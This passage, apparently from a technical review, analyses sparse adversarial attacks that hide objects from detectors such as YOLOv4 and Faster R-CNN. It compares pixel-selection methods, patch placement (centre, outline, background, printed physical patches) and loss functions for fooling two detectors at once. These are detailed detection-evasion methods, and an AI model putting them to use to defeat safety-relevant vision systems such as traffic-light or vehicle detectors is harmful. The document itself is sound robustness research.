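The correlations from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* given earlier show how poorly gradients predict the effect of a full pixel change. The paper also derives a limit on the error. It measures success by the margin $m$, the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The attack succeeds when $m$ falls below zero. If pixel $i$ changes by $v$, the gradient predicts that the margin will change by $g_i\cdot v$. The true change $\Delta m$ satisfies

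$$|\Delta m-g_i\cdot v|\le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

where $C$ is the number of colour channels, $\lambda_i$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes, and colours run from 0 to 1. With three channels and $\lambda_i=0.4$, the error can be as large as 0.6. A predicted fall of 0.3 could then turn out to be a fall of 0.9 or a rise of 0.3.

The paper's remedy, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses gradients to propose pixel swaps and keeps a swap only if it improves the true loss. It draws new pixels at random, with a mild preference for those with the most promising gradients, and sets their colours by the gradient's sign. It also draws the pixels to remove at random, with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least. It does not try the same pixels again until it has accepted another swap.

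Checking the true loss before accepting each swap had by far the largest effect of any part of the method. With 50 changed pixels, an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 3.3% of ImageNet photographs attacked by GRS with the check, and 27.3% without it. Across the models tested, skipping the check raised accuracy under attack by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points. In 17 of the 18 main settings, GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it, and its maximum computation was less than half as large.

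Gradients were better at identifying which pixels to remove than which to add. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.43 for removing pixels and −0.17 for adding them. On four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist attacks, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.65 for removals and at most 0.12 for additions.

GRS scatters its pixels, so it would usually break the contest's region rule. Some classifier attacks do choose pixels in groups. Zhong and Liu extended Sparse-PGD to place a limited number of copies of a given pattern, such as a star or a small square. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, avoid ranking pixels altogether. They add a smooth penalty for every group of neighbouring values that the attack changes:

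$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_i \delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over the changes in one group. With a small $\sigma$, the penalty is 0 for an untouched group and close to 1 for a changed one, so the total roughly counts the changed groups. Because the groups overlap, changes that lie close together add less to the total than scattered ones. Even with this penalty, an attack can still exceed a fixed limit on the number of changed pixels.

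### How the detector attacks use gradients

The detector attacks differ in how far they check the choices that gradients suggest:

| Attack | When gradients choose the pixels | Check of the true result |
|---|---|---|
| HNM-PGD | Once, before the attack | Keeps the best of several pixel limits |
| Object Hider, heatmap | Once, before the attack | Keeps the best of several densities and sizes |
| Object Hider, vote | During a short trial attack | Keeps the best of several densities and sizes |
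| Liu and colleagues | At every restart | Stops when the score no longer rises, and keeps the best version |
| RPAttack | After a trial attack, then every 100 iterations while objects remain | None when adding patches; checks the number of boxes before pruning |

HNM-PGD and Object Hider's heatmap do the least to address the problem, because they fix each mask using gradients from before the attack and never test whether other pixels would work better. Object Hider's vote uses perturbations from an attack that has run for several steps. RPAttack updates its gradients often but never checks whether a new patch has helped. The winning entry is closest to GRS, since it keeps the version with the best true score. But it scores a whole round of changes at once, so it can keep several useless pixels along with a useful one.

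The findings about gradients come from attacks on classifiers that changed at most 100 pixels and gave each chosen pixel an extreme colour in one step. The detector attacks change hundreds or thousands of pixels and adjust the colours gradually, recalculating the gradients at each step. RPAttack also adds up gradients over whole cells, which may cancel some of the errors in individual pixels. Its gradients could therefore be more reliable than those in the classifier experiments, but neither set of experiments measured this.

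A search that checks the true loss can also work on detectors. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) ran Sparse-RS on a small version of YOLOv11, using images in which the detector found exactly one object. Limited to 0.5% of the image, the attack removed the detection in 76.9% of cases, after an average of 432 queries to the detector.

They also tried restricting the search to a small set of pixels that was enough, on its own, for YOLOv11 to detect the object. This lowered the success rate to 64.1%. The restricted search needed only 268 queries on average, but finding the pixels took about 2,125 more. In scenes with several objects, their best attack under the same limit succeeded in 16% of cases, and Sparse-RS did worse. They did not test an attack that chose its pixels from gradients.

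## Whether the centre is the best place to attack

Bao assumed that the object centre is vulnerable and tried no other position, so we cannot tell from the contest scores whether aiming at the centre helped. On Faster R-CNN, the attack rarely suppressed the strongest box. Bao blames this on "rough patch location selection" and concludes that better locations would improve the attack. Bao did not test that explanation, and the small pixel budget or Faster R-CNN's low confidence threshold might explain the failure equally well.

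The cross also makes the claim hard to test. Its lines run far from the crossing point, so when a cross hides an object, the effect may come from pixels near the edge of the box. A fair test would keep the number and pattern of pixels the same and change only their position. Some later experiments come close to this.

### Centre, random and gradient-based placement

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, in the RPAttack experiment on images of sheep described earlier. They changed 2% of the pixels in each image, choosing them at random, from the middle of each detected box, or by using gradients. Every attack in the table used its full budget and kept its pixels fixed, so the total is the sum of the two shares of boxes removed, with a maximum of 2.

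| Regions allowed | Placement | Removed from YOLOv4 | Removed from Faster R-CNN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ten | Random | 87.4% | 60.4% | 1.478 |
| Up to ten | Centre | 98.7% | 81.6% | 1.803 |
| Up to ten | Gradient-based | 98.9% | 95.0% | 1.939 |
| Any number | Random | 98.5% | 87.7% | 1.862 |
| Any number | Centre | 98.0% | 72.9% | 1.709 |
| Any number | Gradient-based | 94.3% | 89.2% | 1.835 |

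With at most ten regions, central placement was clearly better than random placement. It was almost as good as gradient-based placement on YOLOv4, and nearly all of the difference between the totals for central and gradient-based placement came from Faster R-CNN. Without the limit on regions, central placement came last, again because of Faster R-CNN.

The limit could reverse the order because, without it, random placement spreads the changed pixels over the whole image. If 5,000 pixels are scattered over a 500 × 500 image, a 200 × 150 box contains about 600 of them. Each cell of YOLOv4's coarsest grid then contains about 14, and each of the 49 parts that Faster R-CNN pools from the box contains about 12. The scattered pixels therefore disturb every part of every object, while a block in the middle of the box directly changes only a few parts.

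With ten regions, the random pixels have to form ten patches, and all ten can miss an object. The box in this example covers 12% of the image, so if patches can land anywhere, the midpoints of all ten will fall outside the box in about 28% of cases. Patches placed at box centres always hit their objects. Much of the centre's advantage over random placement may therefore come from simply hitting the object. Huang and colleagues do not say whether their random patches could fall outside the boxes. If they could not, the result is better evidence that the centre itself is a good place to attack.

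The two halves of the table, with and without the ten-region limit, are also hard to compare. Every mask allowed under the limit is still allowed without it, yet both centre and gradient-based placement did worse when the limit was lifted. The masks must have differed in shape as well as in the number of regions, so the reversal cannot be attributed to location alone. The test also covers only one kind of animal.

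### What gradient maps show about the centre

Wu and colleagues justified placing DPAttack's stars and grids inside the detected boxes by showing that the gradient of the attack loss was higher there than outside. They computed the gradient at every pixel and drew it as a heatmap over the image, at four stages of an attack on YOLOv4 and four of an attack on Faster R-CNN. The box centres did not stand out in these heatmaps. The team centred its shapes on the boxes without comparing other positions inside them.

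The gradient maps are also limited evidence about which pixels are best to change, because gradients predict the effect of large changes poorly, at least in image classifiers. After the first stage, the image already contained a centred patch, so the later maps show which pixels the detector was still sensitive to once the attack had begun. The loss counts only scores above the detection threshold, so the maps leave out weaker candidate boxes that might later replace the current detections.

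DPAttack's results for different shapes indirectly suggest that an attacker can hide objects without changing the midpoint of the box. On YOLOv4, a 2 × 2 grid cleared every test image, while a plain cross through the midpoint cleared 75%. None of the grid's lines passes through the midpoint if they are spaced evenly about the middle of the box. The grid changed nearly twice as many pixels as the cross, so the comparison does not show that the midpoint is a poor target.

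Zhang and colleagues, the HNM-PGD team, formed their view that shape matters more than location by reading other entries, not by running an experiment. The entries also differed in their losses, budgets and number of attempts, and the published ones all targeted objects or pixels that the detectors were sensitive to. The team's remark therefore suggests that a patch's shape matters more than its exact position on an object, but it doesn't show that a line in an empty part of the image would work.

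### Inside, outline and background

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured how much different areas of an image contribute to an attack. For an area $a$ with mask $M_a$, they optimised the colours $t_a$ inside it and computed

$$AC(a)=\log p(\bar y\mid x+t_a\odot M_a)-\log p(\bar y\mid x)$$

where $\bar y$ is the wrong output that the attacker wants. A larger value means that changing this area brings the detector closer to that output. They then rescaled the values within each image:

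$$nAC(a)=\frac{AC(a)-\min AC}{\max AC-\min AC}$$

The weakest area in an image scores 0% and the strongest 100%. The table gives average scores over 500 images for areas on the object's outline, inside it and outside it, and shows how many percentage points higher the outline scores than the inside.

| Detector | Outline | Inside | Outline's lead | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 25.75% | 23.58% | 2.17 | 7.64% |
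| YOLOv3 | 31.05% | 30.72% | 0.33 | 8.67% |
| YOLOX | 21.72% | 18.48% | 3.24 | 9.16% |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.77% | 23.46% | 3.31 | 11.49% |
| Mask R-CNN | 27.00% | 22.76% | 4.24 | 11.61% |
| Mask R-CNN with Swin | 22.68% | 17.72% | 4.96 | 10.06% |
| DETR | 14.85% | 11.95% | 2.90 | 9.38% |
| DAB-DETR | 19.03% | 15.98% | 3.05 | 11.65% |
| Deformable DETR | 23.95% | 19.64% | 4.31 | 9.33% |

The outline scored highest on all nine detectors. It beat the inside by 2 to 5 points on eight of them, but by only 0.33 points on YOLOv3. YOLOv3 is the detector in the table closest to Bao's main target, YOLOv4, which reuses YOLOv3's prediction layers.

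However, these figures average over the whole inside of an object, which for a dog includes its head, flank and legs as well as its chest. That average could hide a very sensitive centre. The box centre can also lie outside the object, as with the gap in a bicycle frame. The figures are therefore evidence against treating the whole interior as the best target, but they do not measure the centre separately.

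The averages are also far below 100%. Even on YOLOv3, a typical area on the outline had less than a third of the rescaled effect of the strongest area in the image. The best place to attack varies from image to image, and the outline is only a rough guide to finding it.

### An attack that follows the outline

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues turned this finding into an attack called Adversarial Semantic Contour. It builds the mask from the object's shape:

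1. Find which pixels belong to the object. For people, the team used a model that separates body parts, so its outlines also run between the arms, legs, head and torso. For other objects, it used the dataset's own labels.
2. Erode this shape, which means shaving pixels off its edge, to obtain a thin, connected outline.
3. Keep the outline fixed as the mask and optimise its colours with gradient steps.
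4. If the detector still finds the object, sample other pixels around the outline and optimise again.

The last step adjusts the mask without letting it drift far from the outline. If $\theta$ is a set of numbers describing the mask and $\theta_0$ describes the original outline, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,\theta+\beta\,(\nabla_\theta\log p(\bar y\mid\theta,t)+\theta_0)$$

The gradient moves the mask towards more effective pixels, while $\theta_0$ pulls it back to the outline. The setting $\beta$ controls the size of the update. A mask consists of zeros and ones, so the team could not apply this formula directly and instead drew random samples around the outline.

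The next table gives the percentage of people that each detector still found when the masks covered at most 5% of the person's area. C&W (an early method by Carlini and Wagner) and PGD$_0$ both choose scattered pixels from the whole image.

| Detector | 2 × 2 grid | Fixed outline | C&W | PGD$_0$ | Sampled outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
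| YOLOX | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.3 | 9.7 | 13.1 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 32.9 | 10.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Mask R-CNN with Swin | 41.0 | 24.4 | 29.4 | 22.4 | 10.7 |
| DETR | 75.3 | 25.3 | 46.6 | 21.8 | 5.2 |
| DAB-DETR | 18.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 7.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

The fixed outline beat the grid on every detector except YOLOv3, where both hid more than 99% of people. The difference was largest on DETR, which still found three quarters of the people under the grid but only a quarter under the outline. Over 100 images, the outline's training loss also fell faster than that of the other fixed patterns on eight of the nine detectors, with YOLOv3 again the exception.

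The fixed outline's advantage was smaller in other tests. For objects other than people, the grid beat it on both SSD512 and YOLOv3. On two collections of street scenes, where the masks could cover 10% of the object, the outline led by only 1.5 and 2.7 points on Faster R-CNN, but by at least 35 points on DETR.

The fixed outline compared well with attacks that could pick any pixels. PGD$_0$ hid more people on five of the nine detectors, but usually by a small margin. Its scattered pixels would also break the contest's region rule, whereas a closed outline counts as one region.

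The sampled outline hid the most people on every detector. Part of this gain comes from a second attempt, because the team sampled new pixels only where the fixed outline had failed. For other kinds of object, C&W did slightly better than the sampled outline on SSD512 and YOLOv3.

These results are strong evidence that a mask shaped to the object can do better than a pattern fitted to its box. They are weaker evidence against the centre as the best place to attack, because none of the tested patterns was a centred cross and because, for people, the lines between body parts may pass close to the centre of the box.

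### Recent searches for the best position

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) searched positions much more densely in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, though for image classifiers rather than detectors. They ran more than 100 million tests, pasting ready-made square patches at points two pixels apart and recording how the classifier ResNet-50 responded. The most damaging positions were mostly on the object, but much of the object was not especially sensitive.

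They also tested a simple rule that needs no access to the classifier. A segmentation model estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to an object, and the patch goes where the probabilities of the pixels it covers have the highest sum. The table shows how often one of their patches, trained to imitate a plate, made ResNet-50 change its prediction. The fixed rule places the patch at the best of four set offsets from the image centre.

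| Patch size | Fixed offset | Random | Segmentation rule | Best position tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 pixels | 32% | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| 25 × 25 pixels | 15% | 19% | 21% | 79% |

Covering the object helped, but the rule achieved only a fraction of what the best position could. The last column reflects thousands of attempts per image, so a rule that gets one try could not be expected to match it. The gap still suggests that using one rule for all images, such as always attacking the centre, misses many attacks that would succeed elsewhere. A detector might behave differently, because it has to find each object as well as name it.

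MohajerAnsari and colleagues did search for patch positions when attacking detectors. Their attack, PatchBandit, divides the image into possible positions and records how close each is to the nearest object's box, how much it overlaps that box, how much texture it contains, and whether it touches the image border. As the attack tries positions, it learns which of these features predict a fall in confidence. The table compares PatchBandit with a simpler search that ignored the features.

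| Detector | Success with features | Success without | Median queries with features | Median queries without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 78.9% | 1,079 | 1,013 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 89.6% | 177 | 353 |
| YOLOS (transformer) | 59.1% | 61.3% | 290 | 283 |

Knowing where the object was barely changed the success rate, though it halved the number of queries on Faster R-CNN. Position may still matter, because the simpler search could use the results of its earlier attempts. The result suggests that an attacker who can query the detector many times has little need for a rule about where to start. Bao's contest entry had no such access to the two hidden detectors, so a good starting rule was more useful there.

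### Patches that do not touch the object

Detectors also use an object's surroundings. Navaratnarajah and colleagues compared the detected boxes with the small sets of pixels, described earlier, that are enough for a detection on their own. At least part of the set lay outside the detected box in 62% of cases on YOLOv11 and 63% on RT-DETR, a transformer detector. They report 75% for Faster R-CNN, but their breakdown for that detector adds up to about 106%, so the true figure may be nearer 70%.

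Most of these pixels were still inside the box when the detector was confident. For YOLOv11 detections with confidence above 0.91, an average of 94% of the set was inside, compared with 53% for detections between 0.20 and 0.29. The team then applied simple changes, such as blur and noise, to the parts of the sets inside and outside the boxes. On YOLOv11, changes inside removed the detection in 7.8% of attempts and changes outside in 3.3%. The successful changes outside covered 948 pixels on average, compared with 3,001 for those inside. The inside is therefore the more reliable target, but changing a small area of the background is sometimes enough.

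Optimised patches can exploit the background more consistently. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a version of YOLOv3 trained to find cars from above. They compared a patch on the car's roof with three strips around the car and with two strips on either side of it. As a control, they used random patterns in the same places.

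| Placement | Fall in objectness | Fall with a random pattern | mAP (56.2% without a patch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% |
| Three strips around the car | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5% |
| Two strips beside the car | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9% |

The three strips lowered objectness more than the roof patch did, even though they left the car uncovered. The roof patch lowered mAP slightly more. The strips may also have benefited from their size, since at the dimensions used for printing they cover 1.92 square metres in total, compared with 1 square metre for the roof patch.

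When Woo and Lee printed the patches and filmed real cars on a side street, the roof patch worked better than the strips. The roof patch reduced objectness to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while the strips reduced it only to 43% and 75% in two tests. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on exact alignment with the car, whereas a roof patch stays in place on it. Alignment is less of a problem in the contest, where the attacker edits an image file directly.

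*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) stopped a detector from reporting a red light by placing printed patches underneath the traffic light. The patches were large compared with the light. One 45 cm wide, 1.5 times the width of the light, failed as distance increased, while patches 60 and 75 cm wide worked about equally well. An attacker can therefore hide an object without touching it, but these tests give no reason to expect the same from a thin line.

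### How much of the centre claim survives

The centre is still a sensible default for a YOLO-type detector when the attacker can place only a few regions. The attacker can find it from the detector's own box, without the gradients or segmentation that the better methods need. In the sheep test, centre placement did worse than gradient-based placement by 0.2 percentage points on YOLOv4 and by 13.4 points on Faster R-CNN, so the centre is not the best place to attack Faster R-CNN. For DETR, the outline results are even clearer evidence for a different target.

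It is still unclear whether the centre is a special weak spot, even on YOLOv4. One test would be to leave out the middle third of each line in the 3-pixel-thick cross on a 200 × 150 box. This would remove 342 of the cross's 1,041 pixels, which the attacker could use for extra lines near the edge of the box. If the hollow cross hid as many objects as the original, the crossing point would not be the reason that Bao's crosses work. None of the experiments described here includes this comparison or a test in which a whole cross is moved off-centre without changing its size.

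## Loss functions and pixel updates, for one detector and for two at once

The mask determines which pixels may change. The attacker then adjusts their colours in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss. The choice of loss matters because a detector outputs thousands of candidate boxes, and minimising most losses lowers the scores of only some of them.

### Bao's losses for YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN

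For YOLOv4, Bao minimises the highest object confidence in the image:

$$L_{YOLO}=\max_{c\in C,\;b\in B}\text{conf}(c,b)$$

Here $C$ is the set of classes and $B$ is the set of boxes. Once the highest score falls below 0.5, YOLOv4 reports no objects, so the loss matches the goal of removing every detection. NMS does not affect the loss, because it never deletes the highest-scoring box.

The loss ignores where the boxes are and how YOLOv4 labels them, a choice that later work supports. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) compared attacks on the three parts of YOLO's training loss and found that attacking objectness worked much better than attacking the labels or the box coordinates. Some newer attacks do include the coordinates. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) adds a term that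 penalises confident boxes for overlapping a real person. An attack can lower this term by moving a box off the person, but that would not have improved the score in the contest because the box would still count.

Faster R-CNN has no separate confidence, so Bao uses its class probabilities. Number the boxes from 1 to $N$, and let $q_i$ be the highest probability that box $i$ gives to any object class. Bao's two losses are then

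$$L_1=\max(q_1,\dots,q_N)\qquad\qquad L_2=\frac{q_1+\dots+q_N}{N}$$

$L_1$ is the highest foreground probability in the image, and $L_2$ is the average over all the boxes.

Bao runs the attack in two phases. The first uses only $L_1$ and rarely pushes the strongest box below the threshold. If it fails, the second phase uses only $L_2$ to remove as many boxes as possible. Bao separates the losses so that each phase can optimise its own term better.

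The second phase makes sense because the contest gave partial credit. Suppose an image has eight objects, and the attack can lower the strongest box's confidence from 0.98 to 0.60 but no further. Minimising $L_1$ targets only that box, and the attack scores zero if all eight objects remain detected. Minimising $L_2$ no longer aims to clear the whole image, but it may hide six of the other seven objects.

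$L_2$ has its own weakness in that it lacks a threshold. Suppose Faster R-CNN outputs 100,000 boxes, with 200 on objects at a probability of 0.9 and the rest on background at a probability of 0.01. The object boxes contribute 180 to the sum and the background boxes 998. The attack can therefore lower $L_2$ considerably by reducing the probabilities of boxes that the detector would discard anyway.

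Zhang and colleagues chose a different target for Faster R-CNN. They raise the log-probability of the "background" class:

$$z_{C+1}-\log\sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

where $z_j$ is the raw score for class $j$, $C$ is here the number of object classes, and class $C+1$ is background. This is stricter than necessary. A box with probabilities of 0.29 for dog, 0.29 for horse, 0.29 for cow and 0.13 for background is already gone, because no object class exceeds the contest's threshold of 0.3. Bao's losses follow the detector's own rule more closely. Raising the background probability above 0.7 would also guarantee that the box disappears, but it may take more pixels.

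### Which boxes each loss pushes down

If YOLOv4 produces three candidate boxes with confidences of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.30, it will keep the first two, assuming they lie on different objects. The published losses treat the boxes quite differently.

DPAttack, by Wu and colleagues, uses a hinge, which is zero below the threshold $t$ and rises in a straight line above it:

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\max(0,\;f_i^c-t)$$

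where $f_i^c$ is the score of box $i$ for class $c$. With $t=0.5$, the three boxes contribute 0.40, 0.05 and 0.

The contest winners, Liu and colleagues, multiply each confidence by a weight that depends on the band it falls in. For YOLOv4 the weight is 0.01 for confidences up to 0.2, 0.1 up to 0.3, 1 up to 0.4 and 10 up to 0.5. For Faster R-CNN the bands end at 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3. The printed formulas stop at the detection thresholds, so they give no weight for the boxes the attack has to remove, such as those at 0.55 or 0.90. Liu and colleagues write that more confident boxes get larger weights, so the top band presumably continues upwards.

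RPAttack, by Huang and colleagues, uses a squared error. With zero as the target, each box contributes the square of its confidence.

The table lists the derivative of each loss with respect to each box's confidence, which measures how strongly the loss affects that box. It omits minus signs because every loss is meant to lower confidence.

| Loss | Box at 0.90 | Box at 0.55 | Box at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
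| Bao, highest confidence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DPAttack, hinge at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, as printed | none given | none given | 0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, top band extended | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| RPAttack, squared error | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Bao's loss works on one box at a time. It lowers the first box's score until it reaches 0.55, then alternates between two boxes. Meanwhile, the third box's score could rise from 0.30 to 0.50 without affecting the loss. In practice, boxes on the same object depend on many of the same features, so lowering one score tends to lower the others. But the loss has little effect on other objects until it targets their boxes.

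The hinge loss acts on every detected box at once and on no others. If the attack accidentally raises the third box's score above 0.5, that box enters the sum and later updates lower its score, which is how Wu and colleagues suppress false boxes. The squared error penalises such a rise from the start, but part of each update then goes toward a box that was never a detection.

YOLOv4 computes each confidence $p$ by passing a raw output through the function $\sigma$, so backpropagation to the pixels multiplies each derivative in the table by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.09 for the first box, 0.25 for the second and 0.21 for the third. Under the hinge, the box at 0.55 therefore has almost three times as much influence on the pixels as the box at 0.90. A box at 0.99 has a factor of only 0.01, so it can contribute very little to a summed gradient while weaker boxes are still above the threshold.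 Bao's loss avoids this problem because only the strongest box contributes to its gradient.

Zhang and colleagues give even more weight to low-confidence boxes. Their YOLOv4 term sums the logarithms of the confidences, and the derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, which is 1.1 at a confidence of 0.90 and 1.8 at 0.55. The printed formulas contain a sign error. The algorithm maximises the sum of the YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN terms, but maximising the logarithms would make YOLOv4 more confident, so the YOLOv4 term needs a minus sign.

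The losses also differ in how far below the threshold they push the boxes' scores. Wu and colleagues stop the attack as soon as no box is above the threshold, so a box may end at 0.49. Liu and colleagues keep a weight of 10 on such a box until its score falls to 0.4. Zhang and colleagues get a similar margin by lowering the threshold during the attack, from 0.5 to 0.3 for YOLOv4 and from 0.3 to 0.1 for Faster R-CNN. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023), which prints patches on T-shirts, also gets a margin by summing $\max(f,\,0.4)$ over the boxes for detectors with a threshold of 0.5. This sum differs from a hinge loss at 0.4 only by a constant, so it has the same gradient.

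None of the four contest papers that describe these losses tests two losses on the same mask. Their scores also reflect different shapes, budgets and numbers of attempts, so it is unclear which loss is best.

### One update, step by step

The attack repeats a short cycle. In Bao's set-up with YOLOv4, it goes as follows:

1. Put the current colours $P$ into the mask to make a 500 × 500 image.
2. Enlarge the image to 608 × 608 and rescale its colours, as the detector would.
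3. Run the detector and compute the loss.
4. Work backwards through the detector, the rescaling and the enlargement to get the gradient for each colour value in $P$.
5. Move each colour value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Clip any value that has left the allowed range.

The last two steps amount to

$$P\leftarrow\text{clip}_{[0,255]}\left(P-\alpha\;\text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial P}\right)\right)$$

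Suppose a pixel has the colour values (120, 250, 3), its gradient is (0.002, −0.0004, 0.01) and the step is 16 levels. The first value falls to 104. The second rises to 266 and is clipped to 255. The third falls to −13 and is clipped to 0. All three move by the same amount before clipping, although the largest gradient component is 25 times the smallest in magnitude.

Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both give this sign rule. Bao does not name the rule but insists on fixed step sizes, which suggests the same one. The rule suits a sparse attack because the contest did not limit how much a pixel could change, so there was no reason to change some pixels slowly. It also makes the overall scale of the loss irrelevant. If Liu and colleagues multiplied all their weights by 100, the updates would be the same, because only the ratios between the boxes' weights matter.

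Wu and colleagues start $\delta$ at zero. Because $\delta$ replaces the original pixels in their formula, their stars and grids start out black. Zhang and colleagues start from random values.

### Why the resizing belongs inside the computation

Both detectors enlarge the submitted image, which blurs thin lines. With bilinear interpolation, which Zhang and colleagues used, each new pixel is a weighted average of up to four old ones. If the attack changes a vertical line one pixel wide by 100 levels, YOLOv4 may receive one column changed by 100 with a column changed by 18 on either side, or two columns changed by 59 each, depending on where the line falls on the new pixel grid. Faster R-CNN enlarges the image to 800 × 800, which spreads the line over three or four columns.

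An attacker who optimised the 608 × 608 image directly would have to shrink it afterwards. Shrinking would blur the optimised colours, which might make the attack fail, and could also change pixels next to the mask. Including the resizing in the optimisation avoids this. The gradient for each original pixel is then a weighted sum of the gradients at all the enlarged pixels it contributed to, so it accounts for the blending. Bao reports that this also sped up training, because the attack no longer needed strengthening against distortion.

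Tracing gradients back to the original image matters more with two detectors, since they prepare the image in different ways. In the tests in *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (2020), YOLOv3 took images with a long side of 416 pixels and colours scaled to between 0 and 1, while Mask R-CNN took 448 pixels and subtracted an average colour. Gradients computed on these two inputs refer to different pixels, so an attacker cannot add them directly. Tracing both back to the original image puts them on the same grid, where they can be added.

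The attack's copy of the resizing step also has to match the detector's real one. Zhang and colleagues lowered YOLOv4's threshold during the attack because of their resizing function, which they describe as an approximation. The lower threshold adds a margin that keeps a box hidden even if the real resizing gives slightly different pixels.

### Why the steps are whole brightness levels

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many programs rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so the values a file can store become multiples of 1/255. An attack step of 0.01 on this scale equals 2.55 levels, which would move a value of 100 to 102.55. Saving the image rounds this to 103, so the saved image differs slightly from the one the attacker tested.

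Bao makes every step a whole multiple of 1/255 to prevent this. If the starting colours are whole levels too, every image produced during the attack can be saved exactly, so an attack that succeeds in testing still succeeds after the image is saved. Zhang and colleagues also take whole-level steps, of 16/255 in their small test and 4/255 in the contest, but their random starting values need not be whole levels. A value that starts at 100.4 and moves in steps of 4 keeps its fraction until it is clipped.

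Rounding changes each value by at most half a level, which is tiny for an attack that can turn black into white. It matters mostly for boxes whose scores end just below the threshold. If a hinge attack stops with a box at 0.499, rounding could push the score back above the threshold, but this probably wouldn't happen to an attack with a margin of 0.1.

Several studies skip this check and score images with fractional pixel values, according to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of attacks on classifiers. The review recommends saving the images as PNG or JPG files first. For a sparse attack, only PNG would work, because JPG compression slightly alters pixels all over the image and would exceed the pixel budget.

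Bao starts with large steps and reduces them during the attack, but gives no schedule. A pixel value takes 255 steps of one level to go from black to white, but only 16 steps of 16 levels. Large steps can also carry the attack past a local minimum, which is a set of colours that no small change improves even though much better sets exist.

However, large steps cannot settle on a precise colour. If the best value is 100 and the attack climbs from 0 in steps of 16, it reaches 96 and then alternates between 112 and 96 indefinitely. Steps of one level would take it from 96 to 100. The gradient is also more reliable for small changes, so the later, smaller steps should be more accurate than the early ones.

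### Adding the losses of two detectors

The same altered image had to fool both detectors, so Bao adds their losses:

$$L=L_{YOLO}+L_{FRCNN}$$

Bao, Liu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all use plain sums of the detectors' losses, and Bao reports high success "without deliberately balancing the weights". Liu and colleagues weight boxes by confidence band, which balances the detectors somewhat because each detector's bands end at its own threshold. A box at 0.30 gets a weight of 0.1 on YOLOv4, where it is well below the threshold, and 10 on Faster R-CNN, where it is about to become a detection.

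A plain sum can favour one detector. Suppose two colour values have these gradients:

| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Faster R-CNN | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| Sum | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Sum of the two signs | 0 | 2 |

With the plain sum, both values fall. Both changes help against YOLOv4, but the first worsens Faster R-CNN's loss. The weights don't affect the direction of the step when the two detectors' gradients have the same sign. When the signs differ, the step follows the larger gradient, even if it comes from a detector that has already stopped detecting anything.

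Bao's second phase looks vulnerable to this. $L_{YOLO}$ puts its whole weight on one box, while $L_2$ divides its weight among $N$ boxes. Suppose YOLOv4's highest confidence has fallen to 0.40, so YOLOv4 already detects nothing, and Faster R-CNN still has 200 boxes at 0.9 on the remaining objects. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 for YOLOv4's box. For the 200 boxes together, the weighted total is $200\times0.09/N$, which is 0.018 if $N$ is 1,000 and 0.00018 if $N$ is 100,000. If the raw outputs of both detectors are about equally sensitive to the pixels, YOLOv4's gradient is between 13 and 1,300 times as large. Bao's YOLOv4 loss has no threshold, so it would keep affecting the pixel updates long after the last YOLOv4 detection disappeared, though more weakly as the confidence approached zero.

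The crosses still scored 1,174 on Faster R-CNN, so YOLOv4 cannot have completely controlled the attack. The two detectors' gradients may have agreed at most pixels, or Bao's program may have handled the second phase differently from the printed formula. The imbalance could explain the lower score on Faster R-CNN, but a simpler explanation is that Faster R-CNN is harder to attack.

### RPAttack's balancing

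Huang and colleagues set out to stop the attack from concentrating on one detector. They take the sign of each detector's gradient separately, multiply it by a weight and add the results. The printed weight for a detector is

$$w=\max\big(1,\;D(x^*)-D(x)\big)$$

where $D(x)$ is the number of boxes in the original image and $D(x^*)$ the number under attack. If the attack has reduced eight boxes to three, the difference is −5 and the weight is 1. The weight exceeds 1 only when the attack leaves at least two more boxes than there were originally, which should be rare. As printed, then, the formula gives both detectors equal weight for almost the entire attack.

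This may be a misprint. A weight equal to the number of boxes still detected would do what Huang and colleagues intended. Reversing the subtraction would not work, because it would give more weight to the detector that had lost more boxes.

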